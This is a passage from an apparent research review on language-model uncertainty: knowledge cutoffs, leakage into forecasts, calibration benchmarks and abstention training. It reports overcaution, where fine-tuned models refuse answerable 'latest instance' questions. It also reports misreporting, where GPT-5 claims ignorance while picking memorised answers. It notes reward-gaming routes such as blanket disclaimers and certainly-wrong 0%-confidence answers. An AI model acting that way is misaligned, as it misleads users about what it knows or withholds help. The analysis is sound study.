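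This is the transfer test set out at the beginning, applied to answers instead of probes. Unlike the drift study, it doesn't require a classifier trained on cutoff-specific labels. The scores also worsened at different times, by about 0.13 at GPT-5.1's cutoff and 0.17 at DeepSeek's. However, Li and colleagues go too far in calling the cutoff the only variable, because GPT-5.1 is trained for extended reasoning and they classify this version of DeepSeek as a model that isn't.

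The remaining 52% also understates how much information about outcomes the models retain. Suppose a model has memorised an outcome and would normally assign it a probability of 95%. If the instruction lowers that to 75%, the model's Brier score on that question rises from 0.0025 to 0.0625, although it still assigns the right answer the higher probability. Part of the improvement may therefore come from models assigning lower probabilities to outcomes they have memorised.

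A model's written reasoning did not reliably show whether it was using later knowledge. An automated check found no reference to later information in about 98% of the reasoning from ordinary models and 99% from reasoning models. Yet the gap was larger for reasoning models (0.097) than for ordinary models prompted to reason step by step (0.067).

In one of the obvious failures, Gemini-2.5-Flash gave a 100% chance of a new country joining NATO in 2023 and cited ratifications from after the date in its instructions. Another example shows that the real cutoff can be uneven. Asked about a ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon, a model referred to a report of 25 November 2024 that a deal was close, but gave only a 45% chance of a ceasefire. The ceasefire took effect two days after the report.

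### Claims to know and not to know

The probability a model gives doesn't show whether it would classify its answer as recalled or guessed. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models for this classification directly. Their benchmark, FinDendro, contains 2,226 dated facts about the American economy from 1999 to 2026, including inflation rates, month-end share prices and decisions by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

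In the question about inflation in June 2023, for example, the possible values are 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2% and 3.4%. One version of the question asks only for the value. In another, each value appears twice, once with a statement that the model knows the answer and once with a statement that it doesn't know and is guessing. The model chooses one of these eight options, which gives both its answer and its claim about whether it knows that answer.

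Qian and colleagues used two controls to make lucky answers less likely to count as knowledge. They excluded the 47% of numerical questions that a model could answer correctly by picking the value closest to the previous month's. Because the Federal Reserve left its rate unchanged in 78% of months, they also gave rises, cuts and unchanged rates equal weight when averaging accuracy. Guessing would give about 27% accuracy on the remaining 1,340 facts.

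| Model | Right answers | Claims to know | Right when it claims to know | Right when it says it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |

The share of claims includes questions that the controls exclude, so the first two columns cover different sets of facts and the last two are more informative. All five models were right more often on facts they claimed to know, but GPT-5 was also right on 61% of the facts it said it didn't know.

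GPT-5's accuracy shows that its knowledge ends in the third quarter of 2024, which matches its stated cutoff. It denied knowing 46% of the facts from before that point and 100% of those from after it. On the facts it denied knowing, its accuracy was 75% for those from before the cutoff and 33% for those from after. The model therefore said "I do not know" about many facts it could identify, as well as others on which it did little better than guessing.

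If GPT-5's 75% accuracy came from a mixture of knowledge and pure guesses that were right 27% of the time, it must have had usable knowledge of about two thirds of those facts. Its denials could still be true, since a person who can recognise a share price among four options but not recall it could reasonably say "I don't know". The mismatch was largest for share prices, where GPT-5 answered 59% of questions correctly but claimed to know the answer to only 5%.

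Qian and colleagues also compared accuracy within the same periods, to remove the effect of date. For GPT-5, the accuracy gap between facts it claimed to know and facts it denied knowing fell from 34 percentage points to 18. So roughly half of the original gap comes from the period a question is about, and the rest from the model's ability to distinguish between facts from the same period. For GPT-4o, the gap fell only from 49 points to 39. The models' claims appear to reflect both the date and the individual fact, but the study doesn't show whether the models represent these separately.

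On financial facts, Llama-3.3-70B did no better than chance after the second quarter of 2021 but continued to claim knowledge until the first quarter of 2023. Changing the thresholds that define these two endpoints left the gap at six or seven quarters, but it increased GPT-4o's gap from one quarter to six, so GPT-4o's endpoints are much less certain.

*LLMLagBench* places Llama's first drop in performance on general news in February 2023, so Llama's claims may depend on how familiar it is with a period rather than on whether it knows the value in question. Only one model shows such a clear gap, so this could be a coincidence. Still, the measured end of a model's knowledge depends on the questions, as Llama knew a good deal about the news of 2022 but almost nothing about that year's financial figures.

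FinDendro also complicates the comparison of late-2024 forecasts. By its measure, DeepSeek-V3.2's knowledge ends in the same quarter as GPT-5's, before the events that Li and colleagues treat as known to DeepSeek. DeepSeek may have learned about the major events of late 2024 without learning the share prices, as Llama seems to have done for 2022, but the difference between the two models' cutoffs is less certain than their stated dates suggest.

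### A pretended date

FinDendro includes a second test of simulated ignorance. In the prompt, the question about June 2023 inflation follows an instruction to assume that it is 31 May 2023 and answer as of that day. With this instruction, the rate at which GPT-5 claimed to know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%. Llama-3.3-70B's rate fell from 63% to zero, and its accuracy stayed at 41%. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate rose from 37% to 46%.

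For example, GPT-5 said that it didn't know Intel's share price at the end of January 2021, but picked the right value of $55.51. When told that it was still December 2020, it again said that it didn't know and predicted $55.51. Anyone who believed that it didn't know the price would count this as an excellent forecast.

Denying knowledge is arguably the right response here, because nobody on 31 May could know the figure for June. The model fails because its answer still depends on the outcome. This resembles the finding that a date in the system prompt changes the year a model states much more reliably than the year its verbs imply. A supplied date can change how a model labels its answer without changing the information the answer is based on.

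The instruction had more effect in the Metaculus study, where it closed almost half the gap. The answer format may explain much of this difference. A model that gives probabilities can hedge by moving closer to 50%, but one that has to pick a value can only switch to an answer to which it assigns a lower probability.

### Forecasts and facts in the same model

If models represented uncertainty about the future differently, their confidence might be off in a different way on forecasts than on facts. *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie, 2024) tested the confidence of people and chatbots. On predictions of American football games, ChatGPT was well calibrated on average, Google's Bard was somewhat overconfident and people were slightly underconfident. None of the three gave reliably higher confidence to the predictions that turned out to be right. The correlations between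 confidence and correctness correspond to AUROCs of about 0.53 to 0.62 if tied ratings are ignored.

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, a later article on the project, reports that only the human participants were overconfident in a second forecasting study, about the Oscars. It then uses the drawing game Pictionary, where participants estimate their own performance, as a case of epistemic rather than aleatory uncertainty. But the task changes along with the kind of uncertainty. The team also collected its data over two years from successive versions of the chatbots, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, so a difference in results between two of the studies could come from a newer model.

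A difference in difficulty alone can make a model's calibration differ between forecasts and facts. Suppose a model's confidence changes only half as much as its accuracy, and the two agree at 70%. On easy facts that it gets right 90% of the time, its average confidence will be 80%, which is too low. On hard forecasts that it gets right 50% of the time, its average confidence will be 60%, which is too high. The model appears underconfident about the past and overconfident about the future, although a single signal produces both results. People also tend to be underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones.

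Results on scientific forecasting suggest that difficulty matters a lot. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, built questions from 4,760 scientific advances between January 2024 and March 2026. Some ask which of four approaches will solve a problem, and others ask whether a particular result will appear by a given date. This table gives accuracy for events before and after each model's cutoff:

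| Model | Approach, before | Approach, after | Whether it happens, before | Whether it happens, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83% | 79% | 50% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76% | 70% | 50% | 53% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 62% | 59% | 49% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 50% | 47% | 48% | 53% |

The cutoff makes surprisingly little difference. Guessing would give 25% on the approach questions and 50% on the others. The models did no better than chance at judging whether a result would appear, even for results published before their cutoffs. The simplest explanation is that they hadn't learned most of these results. A model may not have learned a narrow finding about opioid receptors, for example, even if it was published before the cutoff.

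Calibration error, which is not broken down by cutoff, was 0.033 for GPT-5.4 and 0.022 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the approach questions, but between 0.16 and 0.31 for every model on questions about whether results would appear. Both types of question concern the same set of advances, so the difference can't come from one type being about the future and the other about the past. It probably arises because confidence stays high when accuracy falls to chance.

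Wu and colleagues come closer to separating types of missing information by giving the models web search, first limited to material from before the cutoff and then without that limit. When GPT-5.4 dated advances made after its cutoff, access to older text improved its score by 0.07 and adding later text improved it by a further 0.44, on a scale from 0 to 1. For events before the cutoff, older text usually gave the larger gain. This matches Young's distinction between uncertainty that more of the same data removes and uncertainty that only other data removes. However, the results describe what information would help the model, not what the model represents.

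The models' poor results on whether advances would happen don't mean that the outcomes were random. In a smaller study of AI research, people given the same evidence as GPT-4o got 73% of such questions right, compared with 52.5% for the model. The researchers told participants to skip any event they recognised, but some may have remembered a result without realising it.

### Problems with confidence scores

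Some reports of severe overconfidence about future events are based on an ambiguous question. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) gave five models 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, all settled in October and November 2025. GPT-5.2 had by far the worst calibration error (0.395), which Nel links to its extended reasoning.

The prompt asked for a yes-or-no answer and then for the probability of "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" to 231 questions but gave a probability below 50% only once. It evidently stated its confidence in its own answer instead, so a confident and correct "no" was scored as a serious error. When its confidence is compared with the accuracy of its own answers, it averaged 80% confidence and 65% accuracy. Claude Opus 4.5, which mostly followed the instruction, averaged 74% confidence and 69% accuracy. The original figure therefore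 greatly exaggerates GPT-5.2's overconfidence, although the model was still wrong 28% of the time when it gave more than 90%.

Karkar and Chopra (2026) probably ran into the same difficulty in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of their geopolitical questions correctly but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its probability of "yes" had always agreed with its answer, the score could have been no worse than 0.34, because a right answer would score at most 0.25 and a wrong one at most 1.

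They also found that, for events after its cutoff, GPT-5's calibration error ranged from 0.09 on geopolitics to 0.26 on sport. That fits the view that the subject matters more than the date, but each category had only 25 questions. With five answers in each of five confidence groups, a perfectly calibrated model that always gave probabilities near 70% would still show an error of about 0.17 by chance.

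A fairer comparison would match forecasts and facts on accuracy. A researcher could choose facts and forecasts that a model gets right 60% of the time, ask for its confidence in the same format, and check whether it is more confident about one group. None of these studies does this, and nearly all their questions were already settled when the researchers scored the answers. They therefore provide very little evidence about whether a model treats the 2028 election differently from an election that has already taken place since its cutoff.

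### Denial of events after the cutoff

A model can also respond to a question about a post-cutoff event by saying that the event didn't happen. *LLMLagBench* gives the example of asking when the boxer George Foreman died. He died on 21 March 2025, but a model whose training data ends earlier might reply that he is still alive as of 2025. The paper uses this example to show that the model grading the answers, whose own knowledge appears to end in July 2024, might accept the wrong reply.

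From data that predate Foreman's death, a model could reasonably predict that he would be alive a few months later, since most men of 76 survive that long. The mistake is to state this prediction as a fact about 2025. The question is also evidence that he had died, because people rarely ask for the date of a death that hasn't occurred. A model that accounted for the possibility that the death came after its cutoff could infer that he had probably died and answer that it doesn't have the date.

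Daily Oracle reports a different kind of error. Some models replied that they couldn't predict the future, despite instructions to give a definite answer. The events had already happened when the researchers asked about them, so these replies treat settled events as unresolved. But the wording of the questions encourages this, because they ask what "will" happen even in years that the training data covers.

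No study appears to have measured how often models call real post-cutoff events false or fictional. A test would need invented events as well as real ones, because otherwise a model that believes every report would get a perfect score. Researchers could tell a model about real and invented deaths from after its cutoff, matched for the person's age and fame, along with some from before it. A model that tracks its cutoff should reject an invented death from a period it knows well, but say it can't check reports of deaths after the cutoff, whether real or invented.

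## Reporting uncertainty honestly

Even if a model gave only a 95% probability that George Foreman is still alive, the user wouldn't know what to do about the remaining doubt. A useful report of uncertainty also has to include whether the matter is settled, whether the training data could have contained the answer, and what would resolve the doubt.

### Three versions of "probably, 60%"

Suppose that in December 2026 a model with a June 2024 cutoff answers "probably, 60%" to three of the questions from the beginning. Fuller answers could look like this:

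| Question | Fuller answer | User's next step |
|---|---|---|
| Did the Nebraska village have more than 300 inhabitants in 1950? | "Probably, about 60%. The 1950 census settled this, but I can't recall the figure and am guessing from similar villages. The census volume will have it." | Look it up |
| Did Law and Justice's candidate win Poland's 2025 presidential election? | "Probably, about 60%, going by what people knew in mid-2024. The vote took place after my training data ends, so any later news report will have the result." | Search recent news |
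| Will the Republican win the 2028 US presidential election? | "Probably, about 60%, but nobody can know yet. My information stops in mid-2024, so newer polls could change this estimate. The vote is in November 2028." | Check newer polls, then wait or hedge |

The difference can be worth money. Suppose a firm will lose $10,000 if it prepares for the wrong winner. At 60% confidence, preparing for the likelier winner leaves an expected loss of $4,000. A free search can remove that loss for the Polish election but not for the American one, so the firm might reasonably pay up to $4,000 to be ready for either result in the American election.

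Without today's date, the model could say only that the Polish result may already be available.

Developers' rules for their models already cover some of this. OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec calls for models to express uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does. It lists limited knowledge, outdated information and limits of the world itself as separate sources of uncertainty, which roughly match the three rows. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, calls for calibrated confidence and for Claude to admit when it doesn't know something. It also calls for Claude to volunteer information the user would want, which would cover the advice to search.

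A word such as "probably" is also less precise than it looks. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked 94 people and ten models what probability a speaker had in mind when using each of 14 such expressions. Seven models gave broadly human-like numbers, but the models' numbers depended much more than people's on whether the statement was true. In one example, ChatGPT wrote headlines for two passages that each called a finding "probable". It used "conclude" for the one on climate change and "suggests" for the one linking vaccines to autism. A model that summarises another model's report could therefore change how certain the report sounds, which is less likely if the report gives a number.

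### Recognising why a question has no answer

*Knowledge of Knowledge* (Amayuelas, Wong et al., 2023) matched 3,437 crowdsourced questions that have no definite answer with a similar number of answerable ones. The unanswerable questions fall into six categories. One contains 659 questions about the future, such as which stock will perform best over the next ten years. The others cover unsolved problems, matters of opinion, false assumptions, hypothetical scenarios and ambiguous wording. There is no category for events after a model's training cutoff or for facts the model doesn't know, because the questions are meant to be unanswerable for everyone.

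GPT-4 separated answerable questions from those with no known answer with an F1 score of 0.762. The 13B chat version of Llama 2 improved from 0.545 to 0.788 after fine-tuning on replies that explained why a question may have no known answer, but it then got slightly fewer answerable questions right. The score measures only whether a reply expresses uncertainty, so a model gets credit for "it is difficult to predict the future" even if the real problem is a false assumption in the question.

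Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Just Say "I don't know"!*, trained models to give the reason. They used four classes: incomplete, futuristic, incorrect and ambiguous. For each class, they

1. wrote five pairs of an answerable question and an unanswerable version of it;
2. had the model rewrite ordinary questions in the same way;
3. told the model what was wrong with each rewritten question and had it write a reply that explained the problem;
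4. had the model score how much each new question and reply differed from the original, and kept only the pairs that differed enough;
5. fine-tuned the model on those pairs, then repeated the process with the improved model.

The trained models detected unanswerable questions better than the original models did in all four classes. This method teaches a kind of uncertainty, but rewriting a question to be about the future also gives it a later date or a future verb, so the model may learn to recognise those.

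*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the distinction between the two elections. It combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively, including "stale" questions about events after training and "answer unknown" questions that have no agreed answer. Some of the 20 models tested were nearly perfect on a small set of known unknowns. On FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change, the more accurate models tended to abstain less when the answer had changed since training.

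The benchmark site Wizwand gives results from May 2026 for three newer models, in *Abstention on AbstentionBench BB Known Unk*, and *Abstention on AbstentionBench FreshQA*. The first two columns show how often each model abstained when it should have:

| Model | Known unknowns | Changed answers (FreshQA) | Accuracy on FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 73% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 96% | 36% | 71% |
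| Gemini 3 | 83% | 20% | 82% |

All three did better on questions that nobody can answer than on questions whose answers had changed. However, the percentages are consistent with totals of only 23 and 56 questions, so 100% and 96% differ by a single question. The FreshQA labels are a bigger problem, because Kirichenko and colleagues counted a question as unanswerable if its answer had changed since the latest cutoff among the models they tested. A newer model may have learned the new answer and been right not to abstain. Unless someone updated the labels, Gemini 3's 20% may partly reflect more recent knowledge.

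This benchmark counts a reply as an abstention if it contains a caveat or any expression of ignorance or uncertainty. The reply "nobody can know yet" about the Polish election would therefore pass, although it is false.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) asked 14 models 3,000 questions, divided equally among post-cutoff events, obscure facts, invented people and things, and documents with the answer blanked out. Their overall score combines declining to answer, avoiding false claims and calibration. Across models, scores on post-cutoff events correlated at 0.82 with scores on obscure facts, 0.95 with scores on invented people and things, and −0.21 with scores on documents with the answer blanked out.

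This pattern would fit a general tendency to hold back when a model lacks stored knowledge. But correlations across models can't show that each model has only one uncertainty signal. The four Claude models scored far above the other ten, and a developer that trains its models to admit one kind of ignorance probably trains them to admit others, which could produce the correlations even if the signals are separate. The test also includes no unresolved events and doesn't reward models for giving the right reason.

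Models that declined or hedged more often were not reliably better calibrated. GPT-5.4-mini did so on only 28% of questions but had the second-best calibration on the answers it gave. Claude 4.5 Haiku did so on 86% and had fairly average calibration. These rates come from an automatic classifier, which understated how often models declined or hedged by about 14 percentage points in a sample that people checked.

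The study also shows why a report has to make clear what its number refers to. Models were supposed to report a confidence of 0 after declining to answer, but did so between 7% and 80% of the time, depending on the model. Some gave values such as 0.95, probably expressing confidence in the decision to decline.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives newer models an overall score for factual recall and hallucination. Gemini 4 Carbon scored highest at 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Fable 5.1 gave the most right answers, 68%, so its third place must come from how it handled the questions it couldn't answer. The scores don't measure the reasons models give.

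### Doubt that does not reach the answer

A model may represent a reason for uncertainty without stating it in its answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models trained for extended reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. The reasoning models often gave definite final answers after expressing doubt in their written reasoning.

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for this doubt in hidden states. They gave five open reasoning models unsolvable mathematics problems, including some that lacked necessary information, and told them to reply "I don't know" in such cases. The models did so for only 17% to 54% of the problems. Yet by the end of the reasoning, linear probes distinguished solvable from unsolvable problems with an accuracy mostly above 80%.

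The probes' accuracy rose as the reasoning went on, so they may partly detect doubts the model has already written down. Even then, the model's final answer would not reflect the doubts in its reasoning. When the researchers interrupted models that were going in circles and asked for an answer, the models correctly said "I don't know" at some point in more than half of cases. A system that monitored hidden states and nudged the model towards abstaining raised abstention rates to 61–78% and reduced accuracy on solvable problems by at most 2.5 points.

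Forecasting questions show a similar gap. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, 12 models were given questions such as whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days. They had to give a probability, search the web or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. They gave a probability in 6.5% of cases when they saw only the question, and in 54% when they also saw a panel of market indicators. But when they were told to classify the question first, they called it irreducibly uncertain 90% of the time, and then almost never gave a probability.

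The models can therefore name this kind of uncertainty when asked, but often don't do so unprompted. The 54% figure somewhat overstates the failure, because only 7.5% of replies gave a probability at least 15 points away from 50%. A forecast of 53% for next month's share price is quite honest if it comes with a statement that nobody can know the answer yet, but this test still counts it as an error.

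Models don't seem to learn to express doubt honestly just from predicting text. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model only on classical Chinese. They measured its perplexity, which is higher when a text is less expected, on prompts about history. Perplexity averaged 31 for real events, 75 for invented events, and 133 for real people in invented situations, such as the poet Su Shi presenting the art of flight to the court.

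The model's replies did not reflect this difference. They contained markers of doubt 8.3% of the time for familiar questions and only 3.5% for unfamiliar ones. The likely reason is a literary convention in which officials say "this foolish minister does not know" before giving a detailed answer. This gap is only suggestive, because it comes from seven snapshots of one training run, and because perplexity measures how poorly the model predicted the prompt, not whether it could answer a question about it. But none of the eight models tested, in three languages, learned to express uncertainty where it was warranted.

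### Rewards for a calibrated number

Reinforcement learning can train a model to state better probabilities. In a method called RLCR, by Damani and colleagues, the model writes several answers to a question and gives each a confidence c between 0 and 1. A grader marks each answer as right (y = 1) or wrong (y = 0), and the answer earns the reward

R = y − (c − y)²

Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. The second term of the reward is the Brier score. If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest, at p², when the stated confidence c equals p. With p = 0.6, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average and stating 90% earns 0.27. Because p² rises with p, the model also earns more by finding answers that are more likely to be right.

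*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the penalty has to be bounded. A logarithmic penalty also favours honest probabilities, but an answer given with an honest confidence of 60% would earn an average reward of about −0.07. The model could do better by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence in it, which earns exactly 0.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that averaging over users with different tolerances for error also gives the same reward. Suppose a user wants an answer only if the model's confidence c is above a threshold t, so that a right answer is worth 1 − t and a wrong one is worth −t. If t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average value is c − c²/2 for a right answer and −c²/2 for a wrong one, which is half of R in both cases.

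The reward depends only on the stated confidence and whether the answer was right. A 60% answer about the village and a 60% forecast of the election both receive an average reward of 0.36, so this training teaches a model how much uncertainty to report, but not what kind.

It may not always teach even that. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that the model learns only from confidence values it produces. If it always writes 90% or more, it is never rewarded for writing 60%. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combined a Brier term with several other rewards and found that removing the Brier term made little difference or even helped.

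*ConfTuner* (2025) trains the confidence tokens directly instead. After the model answers, the method calculates the squared error for every possible confidence value and averages these errors, weighted by the probability the model gives each value. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the expected error is 0.25 for the token "50", 0.24 for "60" and 0.33 for "90", so the expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on "60". The model can learn this without generating "60" during training, although it will still learn slowly if it initially gives that value a very low probability. The label is again only right or wrong, so the model doesn't learn the reason for its uncertainty.

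A researcher could also teach the model to state a probe's estimate. They would train a probe on questions with known outcomes, run it on new questions, write its readings into example answers, and fine-tune the model on those answers. The probe for forecasts by Sarfati and colleagues would be a natural choice because it was better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, but it predicts only whether an answer is correct. To teach the model to report the kind of uncertainty as well, the researcher would need a second probe for whether the event is settled, and no such probe has passed the tests set out at the beginning. Fine-tuning also changes the hidden states, so the researcher would have to check that the probe's readings were still accurate afterwards.

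### Training models to abstain

Other methods reward a model for declining to answer. One common scheme gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward for giving it is 2p − 1, so the model should abstain when p is below 0.5. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the reward for abstaining depend on the question's difficulty. Abstaining earns a bonus of 1 if none of the model's attempted answers to the question are right, and a penalty of 1 if all of them are. On Llama-3.1-8B, this beat the fixed scheme on only 17 of 31 test sets, in a single training run.

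The fixed scheme works badly for yes-or-no forecasts. A model can be right at least half the time by choosing the likelier side, so it never gains by abstaining, even when the question is about a die roll. On a question with many possible answers, it would abstain whether the answer was in an old census or didn't exist yet.

Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, started from a failure much like the one Liu and colleagues described. When the model Qwen3-4B noted in its reasoning that a problem lacked a premise, it still made up an answer more than 40% of the time. They trained it on a single problem, about the cost of a payphone call whose opening rate is missing:

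1. A frozen copy of the model gets an instruction to answer if the given information is sufficient and to abstain otherwise.
2. The model being trained, which doesn't get the instruction, writes 32 attempts at the problem.
3. At each token of these attempts, the researchers compare the two models' probabilities for the next token.
4. They adjust the model so that its probabilities move closer to those of the frozen copy, and repeat the process ten times.

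On new problems, the share of unanswerable questions that the model handled correctly rose from 47% to 86%, while accuracy on answerable ones fell from 91% to 87%. Training on the same payphone problem with the missing rate restored gave no overall improvement, so the gain depended on the rate being missing. The success of such a small change suggests that the model could already recognise when information was missing. But it learned one broad response to insufficient information. It might well give the same reply about the village and both elections, since none of those questions contains its answer.

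*Calibrated Enough to Know* describes training a model to decline questions when the outcome is a matter of chance and answer them when the supplied data settles it. The 540 invented training examples were mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. The trained 3B model never gave a probability on the original share-price questions, and it also declined most questions about cryptocurrency, sport and weather. The drawback is that a user who asks about the 2028 election may want a forecast, and a refusal gives them less information than "60%, but nobody can know yet".

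Training can also teach a model to describe different gaps in its knowledge differently. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) describes a model with a stated cutoff of December 2035 in an invented timeline. For made-up events between 2030 and 2035, the preferred reply is that the knowledge base has no record of the event. For made-up events from 2036 onward, the preferred reply is that the event comes after the cutoff. In both cases, the rejected reply is an invented answer given with confidence.

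These pairs teach the model to distinguish kinds of uncertainty as well as to abstain. But the model can choose the right wording from the year in the question alone, and neither group contains events that are still undecided. A better training set would include events from the same month, some settled and some not, and would reward the model for giving the right reason as well as a calibrated number.

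### Disclaimers, refusals and failing probes

The easiest way for a model to appear honest is to add "my information may be out of date" to every answer. On a benchmark that counts caveats as abstention, the model could then flag every question it would answer with outdated information. But if only 10% of its answers were out of date, nine out of ten warnings would be unnecessary, and users would probably learn to ignore them. Benchmarks therefore also need to measure how often abstention was justified, as AbstentionBench does.

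Refusals can also withhold useful information. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models refused 54% of prompts about the most recent instance of something, such as the latest host of the Summer Olympics. The models made up answers to only 5%, and 25% of answers were current at the cutoff. These results were better than the base models', but a model could often answer "the latest I know of is Tokyo in 2021" instead of refusing.

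The opposite error is presenting a recalled outcome as a prediction. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, reduced this error by training two models to check whether an answer uses knowledge from after a given date.

More abstention also doesn't mean that a model is doing what the user asked. In tests of open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) found that adding a line about abstaining to the prompt made models decline to answer more often, but not in line with the confidence threshold the prompt specified. Measured abstention rates can also be unreliable. For one model, two ways of classifying the same replies gave rates of 20% and 1%.

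The answer format can undo good training. In *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), leading models working from an incomplete memory never stated a wrong value when they could reply in free text, but they gave the outdated value from memory in 72% to 100% of cases when the software required a number and offered no way to decline. The model trained on dice and coins became unreliable when the format left no room for reasoning, and in one run of a variant it gave probabilities for all 48 unpredictable questions. A form with a field for "not settled yet" or "after my training data" would at least let the model record why it is uncertain.

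Using probes also carries risks, because they can become less reliable on new material, as the forecasting and truth probes did. If a system uses the drift probe only to decide when to search, a false alarm causes one unnecessary search. But if a model tells a user that an answer has changed because the probe's score is high, a false alarm leads it to misinform the user.
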